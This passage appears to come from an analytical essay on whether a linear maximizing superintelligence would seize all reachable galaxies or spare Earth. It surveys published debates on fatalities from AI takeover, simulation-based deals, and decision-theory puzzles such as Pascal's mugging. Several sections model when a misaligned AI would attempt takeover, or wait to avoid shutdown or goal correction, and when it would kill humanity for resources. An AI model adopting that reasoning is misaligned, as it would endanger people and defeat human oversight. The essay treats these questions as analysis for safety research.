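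10⁴⁷ operations per second is close to what the Sun's output allows at room temperature if each operation erases one bit. Bostrom therefore doesn't assume a colder future or reversible computing, either of which could raise the total. He also estimates that about 10³⁵ biological people could live if a tenth of the stars had a habitable planet and each planet held a billion people for a billion years. In his digital estimate, the same stars support 10²³ times as many lives.

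Because the estimate multiplies and divides its assumptions, an error in any of them changes the answer by the same factor. The total falls to 10⁵⁵ if running a human mind takes a thousand times more computing than Bostrom assumes, and rises to 10⁶¹ if it takes a thousand times less. A rough estimate on LessWrong is 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each, a million times lower than Bostrom's. It is lower mainly because it assumes 10⁴² operations per second for each star, as Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) did.

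A thousandfold error changes the value of every galaxy by the same factor, so a linear agent would still take the same ones. The error could matter only if the agent also had other goals to weigh against taking them.

The definition of a happy mind causes the same trouble as the definition of a paperclip. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person. If running a mind takes computing in proportion to its neurons, and a happy mouse counts as much as a happy person, an agent could score about a thousand times higher by filling its computers with simulated mice. It would score higher still by running the simplest program that met its definition of happiness, though few people might recognize that as a happy life. Anyone who wanted to fill the universe with happy minds would have to say how much each kind is worth, and the answer could affect the outcome as much as the number of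 stars does.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, thinks energy is also the most likely limit on the Solar System's population once biological people can build their own habitats. The Sun gives off about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, and Earth can support at least 11 billion people, so the Solar System could support about 20 quintillion at once. Newberry also notes that Bostrom's totals are for how many people could exist. To get the expected number, we would have to multiply by the chance that anyone settles the galaxies and uses them this way.

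### How much of the matter is usable

Bostrom's estimate uses only starlight, and stars are a small part of what is out there. Sandberg and colleagues estimate the mass that probes could reach at 99 per cent of light speed:

| Form of matter | Share of reachable mass |
|---|---|
| Dark matter | 85% |
| Gas between galaxies | 14% |
| Stars and their remnants | 0.8% |
| Gas between stars | 0.3% |
| Black holes | 0.02% |
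| Planets and other condensed matter | 0.001% |

Ord puts dark matter and the plasma between galaxies at 98 per cent of all matter. He doubts that anyone could use either, since nobody knows how to use dark matter and the plasma may be too thinly spread to collect. An agent that could collect the plasma would increase its supply of ordinary matter about fourteenfold.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an agent might be able to annihilate dark matter for energy, even if it can't build anything from it. An agent trying to maximize computations would gain an enormous amount from that energy. A paperclip maximizer would gain almost nothing, since it can't make dark matter into clips and already has more energy than it needs.

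Stars also release little of the energy they contain, turning less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light over their whole lives. Matter spiralling into a black hole heats up and can give off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light before it falls in, at least 57 times as much. If an agent could feed its stars to black holes and capture that light, Bostrom's total would rise from 10⁵⁸ to nearly 10⁶⁰. Nobody knows how to do this on such a scale, and the matter that falls in is no longer available for building computers or paperclips.

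How much an agent loses by arriving late also depends on how it gets its energy. If it can use only starlight, every star that burns out before it arrives is a serious loss. If it can release even a few per cent of the mass of ordinary matter as energy, the starlight it missed is a tiny fraction of the energy still available.

### Many computations or one large one

An agent that wants as much computation as possible in total has a use for every galaxy, because computers built from each galaxy's matter add to the total even if they never send their results elsewhere. The same goes for happy minds, if a happy life is worth just as much in a galaxy that has lost contact with all the others.

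An agent that wants to carry out the largest single computation, such as the deepest possible analysis of chess, has to bring the results together. It could do all the work in one large cluster of galaxies held together by gravity, such as the Virgo cluster, which has about a thousand galaxies. It could also use the 2 billion or so galaxies near enough to send results back, but Ord shows that these extra galaxies might help very little.

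Distant galaxies must send back their results within about 150 billion years, before the expansion cuts them off. The background will by then be about 6,000 times colder than today, so they could do 6,000 times as much computation with the same energy. The home cluster can keep computing after that, and after 500 billion years the background will be about a billion times colder than it was at the cutoff. A billion distant galaxies might therefore contribute only as much computation as one galaxy in the home cluster could do later. If the home cluster has a thousand galaxies, that would add about 0.1 per cent to its total.

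Bennett and colleagues argue in their reply that the agent loses nothing by computing early, but in their model it can still do far more once the universe is cold, so the comparison still holds. If the agent can't use that later gain, perhaps because no hardware works at such temperatures, distant galaxies become much more valuable. Two billion of them could then allow about a million times as much computation as a single cluster.

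Whether calculating digits of pi is a linear goal depends on whether duplicates count. Two galaxies that have lost contact can't usefully split the work, because no known method reaches the later digits with much less computation than working out all the earlier ones, so each galaxy would mostly repeat the other's work. An agent that counts every stored digit, including duplicates, still has a use for both galaxies. If it counts each position in pi only once, the second galaxy adds very little, and the goal stops being linear at about the size of the largest region whose parts can stay in contact.

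## Whether a linear maximizer would spare Earth

Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that people are safe because an agent with 20 billion galaxies within reach would gain almost nothing from taking one small planet. In their view, the Solar System is so large, and so nearly uninhabited, that a machine could get plenty of metal and energy without disturbing anyone.

Earth is a tiny part of the matter and energy available. It intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light and has about three millionths of the Sun's mass. If an agent surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could keep Earth lit by leaving a gap in them. The collectors would have to move aside as Earth orbited, because a permanent slot along the whole orbit would let through about 43 parts in a million of the light, nearly 100,000 times as much. Earth's mass is less than one part in 10²⁷ of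 the mass of all the stars in the affectable universe.

### A small cost to an agent that gains nothing

Under the marginal rule, the agent still takes Earth, because it can have Earth as well as everything else. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates this with Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth's share of the sunlight corresponds to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but nobody should count on getting it, because the size of his fortune is very little evidence that he wants to send it.

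Yudkowsky means the comparison narrowly and doesn't claim that Arnault never does any good. A billionaire has many wants, and a stranger's letter might appeal to one of them, but a paperclip maximizer wants only paperclips, and a gap in its collectors would mean slightly fewer of them.

If an AI did want people to survive, keeping them alive would take little of the Solar System's energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so everyone alive uses about 800 billion watts in total, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

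Nate Soares applies the same reasoning to living things in *But why would the AI kill us?* An indifferent AI would gain by burning the biosphere if that released more energy than it took to extract. Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight delivers to the same area. That is roughly right for land, but all life on Earth holds only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 50 millionths of a second. The biosphere would be worth burning only early on, before the AI had collectors around the Sun.

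The agent might take the Sun apart for its matter, since, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years. Sparing people would then mean giving them another source of light. A lamp that gave Earth as much light as it now gets from the Sun would need to fuse about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second, or between one and two millionths of Earth's mass over a billion years. That is a tiny fraction of the matter the agent would have, but a pure paperclip maximizer would still have no reason to build the lamp.

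### Where the expansion starts

A linear maximizer would gain far more from saving time than from Earth's material. Waiting a year puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of range, and at that rate the agent loses an Earth's mass of matter about every tenth of a nanosecond. If wrecking Earth let it launch its probes one second sooner, it would gain about 10 billion times Earth's mass.

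Not sparing Earth could well save the agent more than a second. The agent begins with Earth's mines, factories and power stations, and the fastest way to expand from there may leave the planet unfit to live on. People now use about 20 trillion watts. If industry on the surface doubled that every year for ten years, its waste heat would come to about a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. That is enough to warm the planet by roughly 10°C, before melting ice and extra water vapour add to the warming.

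This argument also applies to goals that aren't linear. Yudkowsky and Soares make it in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about an AI that wants only a few solar systems. Such an AI could get everything it wants without killing anyone, but its work would still start on Earth, and if it didn't care about people, it might not bother to keep the planet habitable.

People disagree about how much trouble it would be for the AI to spare Earth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guesses in a comment on Soares's essay that keeping Earth liveable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year. It might not slow the AI down at all. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi observes that a sensible AI would want to be sure it could control its probes before sending them across the universe. If that took a long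 time anyway, the AI could build its first industry on Mars and lose little.

People could also be a threat, because a civilization that has just built one superintelligence may be able to build another, which could compete with the first for galaxies. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to catch every attempt, especially if they tried to evade surveillance. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that a few superintelligent guards per person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

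Most agents would find Christiano's numbers reassuring, but a linear one might not. To a linear agent, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the affectable universe is as bad as losing 20 galaxies for certain. A pure paperclip maximizer would kill everyone if doing so removed that last bit of risk and added none. In practice, attacking humanity could also be risky, at least while the machine was still weak, and people might be useful to it for a while.

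The supplement compares people's prospects with those of chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about them and hardly anyone wants them dead. People clear the forests where chimpanzees live because they want the land and wood, even though they have plenty of land elsewhere.

The comparison shows how a stronger species can destroy a weaker one without malice. But chimpanzees still exist, partly because some people spend money to protect them. Land is also much scarcer for people than planets would be for a superintelligence. If people could leave every chimpanzee alone by giving up a billionth of their income, they would probably do it.

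### Whether a little care would be enough

Christiano argues that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. He estimates that killing them would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources. A month's delay comes to about one part in 60 billion, within that range. So even a very weak preference about people, for or against, would matter more to the AI than the extra resources. He therefore thinks the question is whether an AI would care about people even slightly, and that those who expect certain death have not answered it.

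Christiano gives several reasons to think that an AI might spare Earth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. AI systems would probably get their preferences through a messy process, as people did. A mind could come to care a little about the civilization that made it in many ways, and Christiano knows of no example of an intelligent system that reliably wouldn't. Competition would do little to eliminate such a preference, because giving up a trillionth of one's resources would hardly be a handicap.

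He still thinks an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people. If rival AI systems were at war, a few days' delay could decide which of them got most of the universe. A weak AI might kill people to win control or to carry out a threat. An AI might also have a particular use for Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre. He thinks an AI might also kill people for their resources out of pure indifference, but he considers this less likely than any of the other reasons.

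Soares answers that his essay was about an AI that is completely indifferent. Whether a real AI would be indifferent is a separate question. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something similar to people, but it might then replace people with an improved version, which he counts as killing them.

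Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Suppose an AI picks up millions of preferences from its training, including one for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. The preference would also interact with the AI's other preferences. People who love nature might still want to stop insect larvae from eating other animals alive, and an AI that loved people might likewise want to change them.

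Christiano replies that most people who tried to help a weaker species, and found that it hated their help as much as being murdered, would try something else. An AI doesn't need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that people object to dying. This seems right about bare survival. The examples from the supplement are better evidence that people might survive and have a bad future than that they would go extinct.

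In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if AI systems took all power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AI systems that took all power would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, either because they cared about them or because somebody else would compensate the systems for doing so.

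A small reason to save people might not be enough. An AI could be so impatient that a month's delay seems a great loss, or be caught in an industrial race that it must win. It could also never get round to saving people, since organizations are bad at pursuing very minor aims unrelated to the rest of their work. Greenblatt gives such failures about a 20 per cent chance, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small reason exists and is enough.

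Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent if misaligned AI takes over, taking into account deaths from the takeover itself and the chance that an AI cares a lot about people. He expects about half of all people to die as a result of such a takeover. These are guesses from notes he calls low-effort. One reader who accepts his reasoning puts the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

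Survival can also mean different things. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boil takes fewer resources than preserving Earth. Keeping them only as computer simulations might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, or less. An AI that was barely willing to use resources on human survival would presumably choose the version that satisfied it with the fewest resources.

### Trade with people

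An AI that cares nothing for people might still keep them if they had something to sell. Economists have a well-known result, Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
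|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both goods faster, but it is especially fast at buns. It therefore makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, and both countries save time.

The law of comparative advantage compares trade between two countries with no trade, not with one country taking the other's land. It also assumes that the other country's workers will go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. Yudkowsky says that hoping to buy Earth's sunlight from a superintelligence is like planning to get $77 from Bernard Arnault for an Oreo cookie. Arnault might value the cookie at more than $77, but he can buy one for much less elsewhere.

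A person needs about 100 watts of food. Crops store at most about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, so growing that food takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels could turn that sunlight into about 2,000 watts of electricity. A person would be worth keeping for their work only if they were more useful to the agent than any machine it could run on 2,000 watts.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful, even about a paperclip maximizer. In his model, people own zinc that the machine wants, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the machine buys. If it is too strong to punish but people can flee to a rival machine, it takes less so that they will stay. If they can't flee, a patient machine takes only part of what they produce, because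 taking everything would leave it less to take later. The worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the machine and the machine is short-sighted.

This could describe a period in which the machine still depends on human industry. After that, patience would make a linear maximizer more likely to replace people, because it would accept a few years of lower output to get something more productive. Soares expects a capable enough AI to take people apart and build better trading partners from their atoms.

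While the AI still needs people, they might offer their help in return for a promise to spare Earth. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that nobody could punish the AI for breaking its word once it was a superintelligence. A pure paperclip maximizer would then keep the promise only if a reputation for honesty, or some commitment it couldn't undo, was worth more paperclips than Earth.

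### Buyers elsewhere

People on Earth might survive if someone else gave the AI resources in exchange for sparing them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, though he says he hasn't thought much about which outcome of this kind is most likely. A paperclip maximizer might make such recordings because they take up hardly any matter and the right buyer might trade a star for them. But the buyer may be satisfied with a recording, in which case the AI has no reason to keep the original people alive.

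Matolcsi proposes a deal meant to protect living people. If humanity, or a civilization much like it, builds a superintelligence that shares its values and later settles a large part of the universe, it could run many convincing simulations of worlds where a young AI has just taken over. If the AI in a simulation commits to leaving people alone on Earth, the simulators give it ten real planets to use as it likes. If it doesn't, it can expect at most a computer to run on. An AI that takes over in the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations.

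For a paperclip maximizer the calculation is simple. Let q be the probability that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing Earth gains it ten planets with probability q and loses it one planet with probability 1 − q, so it should spare Earth if

10q > 1 − q,

which holds whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If sparing Earth also delays the AI's expansion, the payment has to be much larger. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay costs at most one part in 100 million of the reachable resources, even with alien rivals closing in, and thinks that enough people would give one part in 10 million to save their families. *Message to Any Future AI* tries a similar approach, and addresses future AI systems directly to persuade even a paperclip maximizer that preserving people is in its own interest.

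Soares raises three difficulties, which Matolcsi quotes and answers. The first is that success may be extremely unlikely. If humanity would have needed 75 lucky coin flips to succeed, there are about 4 × 10²² failures for every success, so the winners could give less than one star per failure even if they gave away every star they had. Matolcsi replies that the relevant rate is how often civilizations roughly like ours succeed, and that this can't be so low. The second is that the winners would have to know what the AI in each failure wanted. Matolcsi thinks they could find out by simulating how such systems arise. The third is that the winners might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi expects at least a few people to keep the promise and intends to be one of them.

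Commenters on Matolcsi's essay also pointed out that people today can't bind their distant descendants to the deal, and that an AI that did take over could run its own simulations, in which young AI systems do well by ignoring the offer. Matolcsi grants that the deal wouldn't prevent killing during the takeover, since a better chance of winning the universe is worth far more to the AI than ten planets.

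### Pure and mixed goals

A pure linear maximizer would decide whether to spare Earth by how many paperclips it expects to result. The sunlight it would forgo, the delay and the danger from rivals are reasons not to spare people. It might still spare them to avoid punishment, to use their work, or because someone elsewhere offers paperclips in exchange. The last reason could endure longest, because a linear agent will give up any planet for enough paperclips. Kindness, nostalgia and respect for its makers would not affect its decision. The example of the chimpanzees' protectors and Christiano's argument about slight care are relevant only to an agent that also wants something besides paperclips.

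Whether a mixed agent would spare Earth depends on how slightly it cares about people. Christiano and Greenblatt measure this care as a share of the agent's resources. A billionth set aside for people's survival is equivalent to 20 galaxies, which is what the agent would lose by delaying for about five years. A trillionth would offset less than two days of delay.

An AI's care for people could instead be a fixed amount added to a linear goal. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's odds imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. It would give up 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, so the reader concludes that it would slow down its industry to spare them. On Ord's estimate of about three galaxies lost a year, however, 8 million stars drift out of reach in less than three minutes, so this AI would kill everyone if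 keeping them alive delayed it by a month.

A logarithmic agent with the same kind of fixed concern for people would spare them even if it cared very little, because a month's delay would take away less than a trillionth of the utility it gains by growing from one planet to one galaxy.

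## Gambles, tiny probabilities and infinite stakes

An attempt to seize the affectable universe might fail, so an agent has to decide what odds it will accept. Suppose it can either have one galaxy for certain or gamble, with probability p of getting all 20 billion and otherwise nothing. A linear agent values the gamble at p × 20 billion galaxies, so it gambles whenever p is more than 1 in 20 billion.

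Now take an agent with the saturating utility function

U(R) = R/(R + 1),

where R is the number of galaxies it gets. One galaxy takes this agent halfway to its ceiling of 1, so the sure galaxy scores 0.5. All 20 billion score almost exactly 1, so the gamble scores almost exactly p, and the agent gambles only if p is above about one half. (A logarithmic agent with U = ln(1 + R) falls in between and gambles above about 3 per cent.)

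The linear agent is risk-neutral, which can lead it to almost certain ruin. Suppose it starts with one galaxy and can repeatedly stake everything it has on a 51 per cent chance of doubling it. Each round raises its expected holding by 2 per cent, so it always plays again. After 34 rounds it has about a 1 in 9 billion chance of owning 17 billion galaxies, and otherwise it has nothing.

This matters most to people when an AI is deciding whether to try to take control. If its developers could somehow guarantee it one galaxy for cooperating, the saturating agent would turn down a takeover with a 40 per cent chance of success, while the linear agent would prefer a takeover with a one-in-a-billion chance.

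It might still not try today, because a failed attempt would probably be its last. Let p be its chance of success now, q its chance if it waits, and s the chance that nobody shuts it down or changes its goal in the meantime. Waiting is better if

s × q > p,

leaving out the few galaxies that the delay puts out of reach. Suppose a takeover would have a 1 per cent chance now and a 50 per cent chance in ten years. Even if the AI has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long with its goal intact, waiting gives it a 5 per cent chance overall, so it waits. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has an s close to zero, and might gamble now on one chance in a million. The rule is the same for the saturating agent if it has nothing to lose, since the size of the prize then cancels out.

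### Games with no fair price

The linear agent's sums have come out so far because the prize was limited. In the St Petersburg game it isn't. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe the game through an imaginary buyer called Lin, who values money linearly and is risk-neutral. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Lin gets $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The prize doubles each time the probability halves, so the average payout is

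½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

A version of the game that pays nothing if it runs past n tosses is worth $n to Lin. The full game is better than every such version, so she values a ticket more than any finite sum, even though its payout is sure to be finite.

Lin has an unplayed ticket, and a stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same rules, plus $100. The ride to the meeting costs $50, less than the $100 she would gain, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's game has finished and paid $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the other ticket had paid, so she could have saved the $50 by staying at home. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also find, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*,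 that an agent that puts an infinite value on such games can't coherently be indifferent between every two tickets with the same odds and prizes.

The philosopher Vann McGee used a different set of bets to argue that a rational agent's utility must have a limit. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, set them out. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and offers an endless list of bets that begins like this:

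| Bet | Loses | Wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if it comes on toss 1 | $9 if it comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it comes on toss 2 | $21 if it comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if it comes on toss 3 | $45 if it comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Each bet is favourable on average, so an agent that values dollars linearly wants them all. But if it takes them all, it loses exactly $1 however the coin lands. If tails first comes on toss 2, for example, it wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. If it takes only the first four, it has a 1 in 16 chance of winning $45 and a 7 in 8 chance of losing $1, which is favourable on average. The large win always depends on the last bet, and an endless list has no last bet. The stakes more than double each time, so if the agent's utility had a limit, the stakes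 would eventually exceed anything it could gain or lose, and the list would have to stop.

Arntzenius and his co-authors think a limit on utility is an ad hoc answer, because similar trouble arises without large stakes. They imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, one more piece leaves her better off, so she takes every piece and loses the Garden. There is only one apple, so limiting her utility wouldn't help. Yudkowsky similarly points out in *Trust in Bayes* that an endless series of swaps could put off reward forever, even for an agent with bounded utility.

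Eve would do well if she could bind herself to stop after a million pieces, but a million and one would be better. A linear agent is in the same position whenever its options improve without end. No available action has the highest expected utility, so the definition of a maximizer doesn't specify what it should do.

### Pascal's mugging

A single large promise can cause trouble too. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward tomorrow. Pascal's utility is linear in happy days of life and has no limit, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected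 reward is 100 happy days and the money is worth only one.

Yudkowsky had already raised the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), as a worry about AI. His mugger wants five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill a number of people too large for anyone to write out in ordinary digits. But the number has a very short definition. This is a problem for an agent that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives higher probability to hypotheses described by shorter computer programs. A few extra symbols in the program make the threat vastly larger and only slightly less probable.

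A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that paying might be just as likely to kill the people as to save them. Yudkowsky had already argued that unless the two possibilities cancel exactly, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by so many lives, would outweigh everything else in the AI's calculation. A person would ignore this result, but an AI built to act on that calculation would have nothing to overrule it. Yudkowsky said he had no satisfactory answer to the problem. A mugger can make a similar argument without claiming magic powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects it.

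The natural defence is to trust a promise less the more it offers. Bostrom's Pascal tries this early on. He puts the chance that the mugger will bring back ten times the wallet's contents at one in a thousand, and the chance of 2,000 times as much far lower. If the probability always fell as fast as the promise grew, no promise would persuade him to hand over his wallet.

Peter de Blanc proved that a large class of agents can't keep doing this. The agent in de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce and that fits the agent's observations. It can make strange programs very improbable, but each program's probability must be at least some positive amount that a computer could calculate from the program. The agent's utility function is computable and unbounded.

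The proof lists all programs in order and records the largest output that any of the first n produces. This record eventually outgrows any function a computer can calculate. The floor on the hypotheses' probabilities shrinks only at a computable rate, so for infinitely many hypotheses, utility times probability is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms doesn't converge, so the agent's expected utility doesn't exist. For agents like this, a computable utility function gives well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded.

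*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) later extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, so the agent can't determine whether launching probes is better than doing nothing. The theorem covers only agents that value their own perceptions. De Blanc compares them to someone who cares about how their family appears to them, not about the family itself. A paperclip maximizer values actual paperclips, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, though de Blanc thinks the argument might generalize.

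An agent can also avoid the result by considering fewer hypotheses, as any real machine would have to. Its averages would then exist, but the most extreme hypothesis it considers could still determine its choices. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) showed that the standard theory of rational choice does not need a limit on utility if the gambles have finite averages. To rely on this, an agent with an unlimited linear goal would have to be confident that every gamble it faces will have a finite average.

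### Why a finite universe doesn't solve the problem

If a paperclip maximizer were certain that it could never get more than 20 billion galaxies, most of this trouble would go away. A St Petersburg ticket with prizes in galaxies would be worth about 35 galaxies, because no prize could exceed 20 billion. If McGee's bets were in galaxies, the bookmaker couldn't cover any bet after the 32nd. An offer from a mugger with one chance in 10 quadrillion of telling the truth would be worth at most two millionths of a galaxy on average.

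The agent can't be certain that its possible gains are finite. If dark energy is fading, there may be no limit on how many galaxies it can reach. More exotic physics might also allow endless computation from a limited supply of energy. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* uses this possibility in a dilemma called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that would buy bednets and certainly save one person from malaria, or to one that researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research could lead to infinitely many blissful lives. If the donor values lives linearly and goes by expected value, the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

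Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, derive this result from few assumptions. Suppose an agent would trade any sure prize for a chance p of some larger finite prize, however small p is. An infinite prize is better than a finite one, so the agent must also prefer a chance p of an infinite prize to the sure prize. With one further assumption, the agent will accept any finite loss to make an infinite prize slightly more likely.

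In one thought experiment, our distant descendants are almost sure, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. They can build an extremely good utopia or look for a way to get infinite value. If they want infinite value badly enough, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the search and continue even as they become surer that it will fail, because they never become completely certain. A paperclip maximizer with a small credence (degree of belief) in unlimited steel could likewise fill its galaxies with laboratories to search for it and never make many paperclips.

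This undermines the simple picture of a machine that methodically turns one galaxy after another into clips, but it weakens the claim on matter less. Research needs energy, equipment and protection from rivals, so an agent that put infinite prizes first would still have reasons to expand. Beckstead and Thomas suggest something similar for people, that whatever helps our descendants flourish in finite ways will probably also give them the best chance of infinite value, if there is one. But the marginal rule would no longer settle what the agent did with a galaxy. The agent would give up every galaxy it owned for an experiment that made an infinite supply even slightly more likely. An offer of ten planets, which was enough to make a simple maximizer spare Earth, would not sway this agent.

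### Putting a limit on utility

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every solution has a drawback. In their story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers him ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The man accepts, and the devil then offers a hundred years with the probability cut by another 0.1 per cent, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and seems well worth taking, but after 50,000 trades the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night. He has to refuse one of the trades, accept a nearly hopeless gamble, or deny that the last deal must be better than the first if each is better than the one before. An agent that denies this can end up with circular preferences, like Omohundro's motorist driving between Memphis, New York and Chicago.

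An agent with bounded utility refuses such a gamble. If U = R/(R + 1), 1,000 galaxies have a utility of 0.999001, while a 99.9 per cent chance of any larger number has an expected utility of less than 0.999, so an agent that owned 1,000 galaxies wouldn't make the exchange. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and find it hard to believe that the 0.1 per cent risk could matter so much.

Bounded utility can also make a decision depend on things the agent can't affect. Wilkinson adapts an old objection that whether we should help people now shouldn't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Suppose the agent with U = R/(R + 1) counts every paperclip that exists, and learns that aliens beyond its reach have made a million galaxies' worth. Its utility is now so near the ceiling that neither one more galaxy nor 20 billion more would add much, but 20 billion would add about a million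 times as much as one. The agent will therefore give up a certain galaxy for about a one-in-a-million chance of 20 billion, whereas before it learned of the aliens it would have required a chance of about one half. A designer could prevent this by having the agent count only the paperclips it makes itself.

A ceiling on value doesn't rule out all long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation hid a terrible past. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already near the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. Someone with a bounded view could therefore prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the past was in fact terrible.

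These are objections to bounded utility as an account of what is good. They don't show that nobody could build a machine that worked this way. Its ceiling could also be far above anything the machine expects to reach. Suppose

U(R) = R/(R + S),

with S equal to 10¹⁵ galaxies. The 20 billionth galaxy is then worth 99.996 per cent as much as the first, so within the affectable universe the agent is practically linear. But even an infinite supply would be worth only 50,000 times as much as the affectable universe, so the agent wouldn't give up 20 billion sure galaxies for it at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If it thought unlimited reach fairly likely, perhaps because of fading dark energy, it would plan mainly for that case, and the plan would still begin with launching probes. A goal therefore doesn't have to be linear without limit to imply a claim on all reachable matter.

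The limit has to cover everything the agent values. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which of several theories of value is right and combines them into a weighted sum, as expected utility theory requires. If any theory in the sum is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too. An AI whose goal combined a term with a high limit and a tiny linear term with no limit would again be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

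Russell and Isaacs think an agent can avoid Lin's mistakes without a limit on utility. They describe Maggie, who finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park, and the park better than staying at home. No ordinary bounded utility function can represent her preferences, but she doesn't make Lin's mistakes. To avoid them, she must not have an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before. A paperclip maximizer with an unlimited goal fails this looser condition too, because one clip, two clips, four clips and so on is such a series.

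### Ignoring small chances, or accepting them

An agent could keep its linear goal and ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The rule fails if taken literally, because any outcome can be split into finer ones. Ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each too improbable to count, and an agent that ignored them all would see nothing to gain from ten happy years. Beckstead and Thomas give a better version, in which the agent ignores the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes except to break ties.

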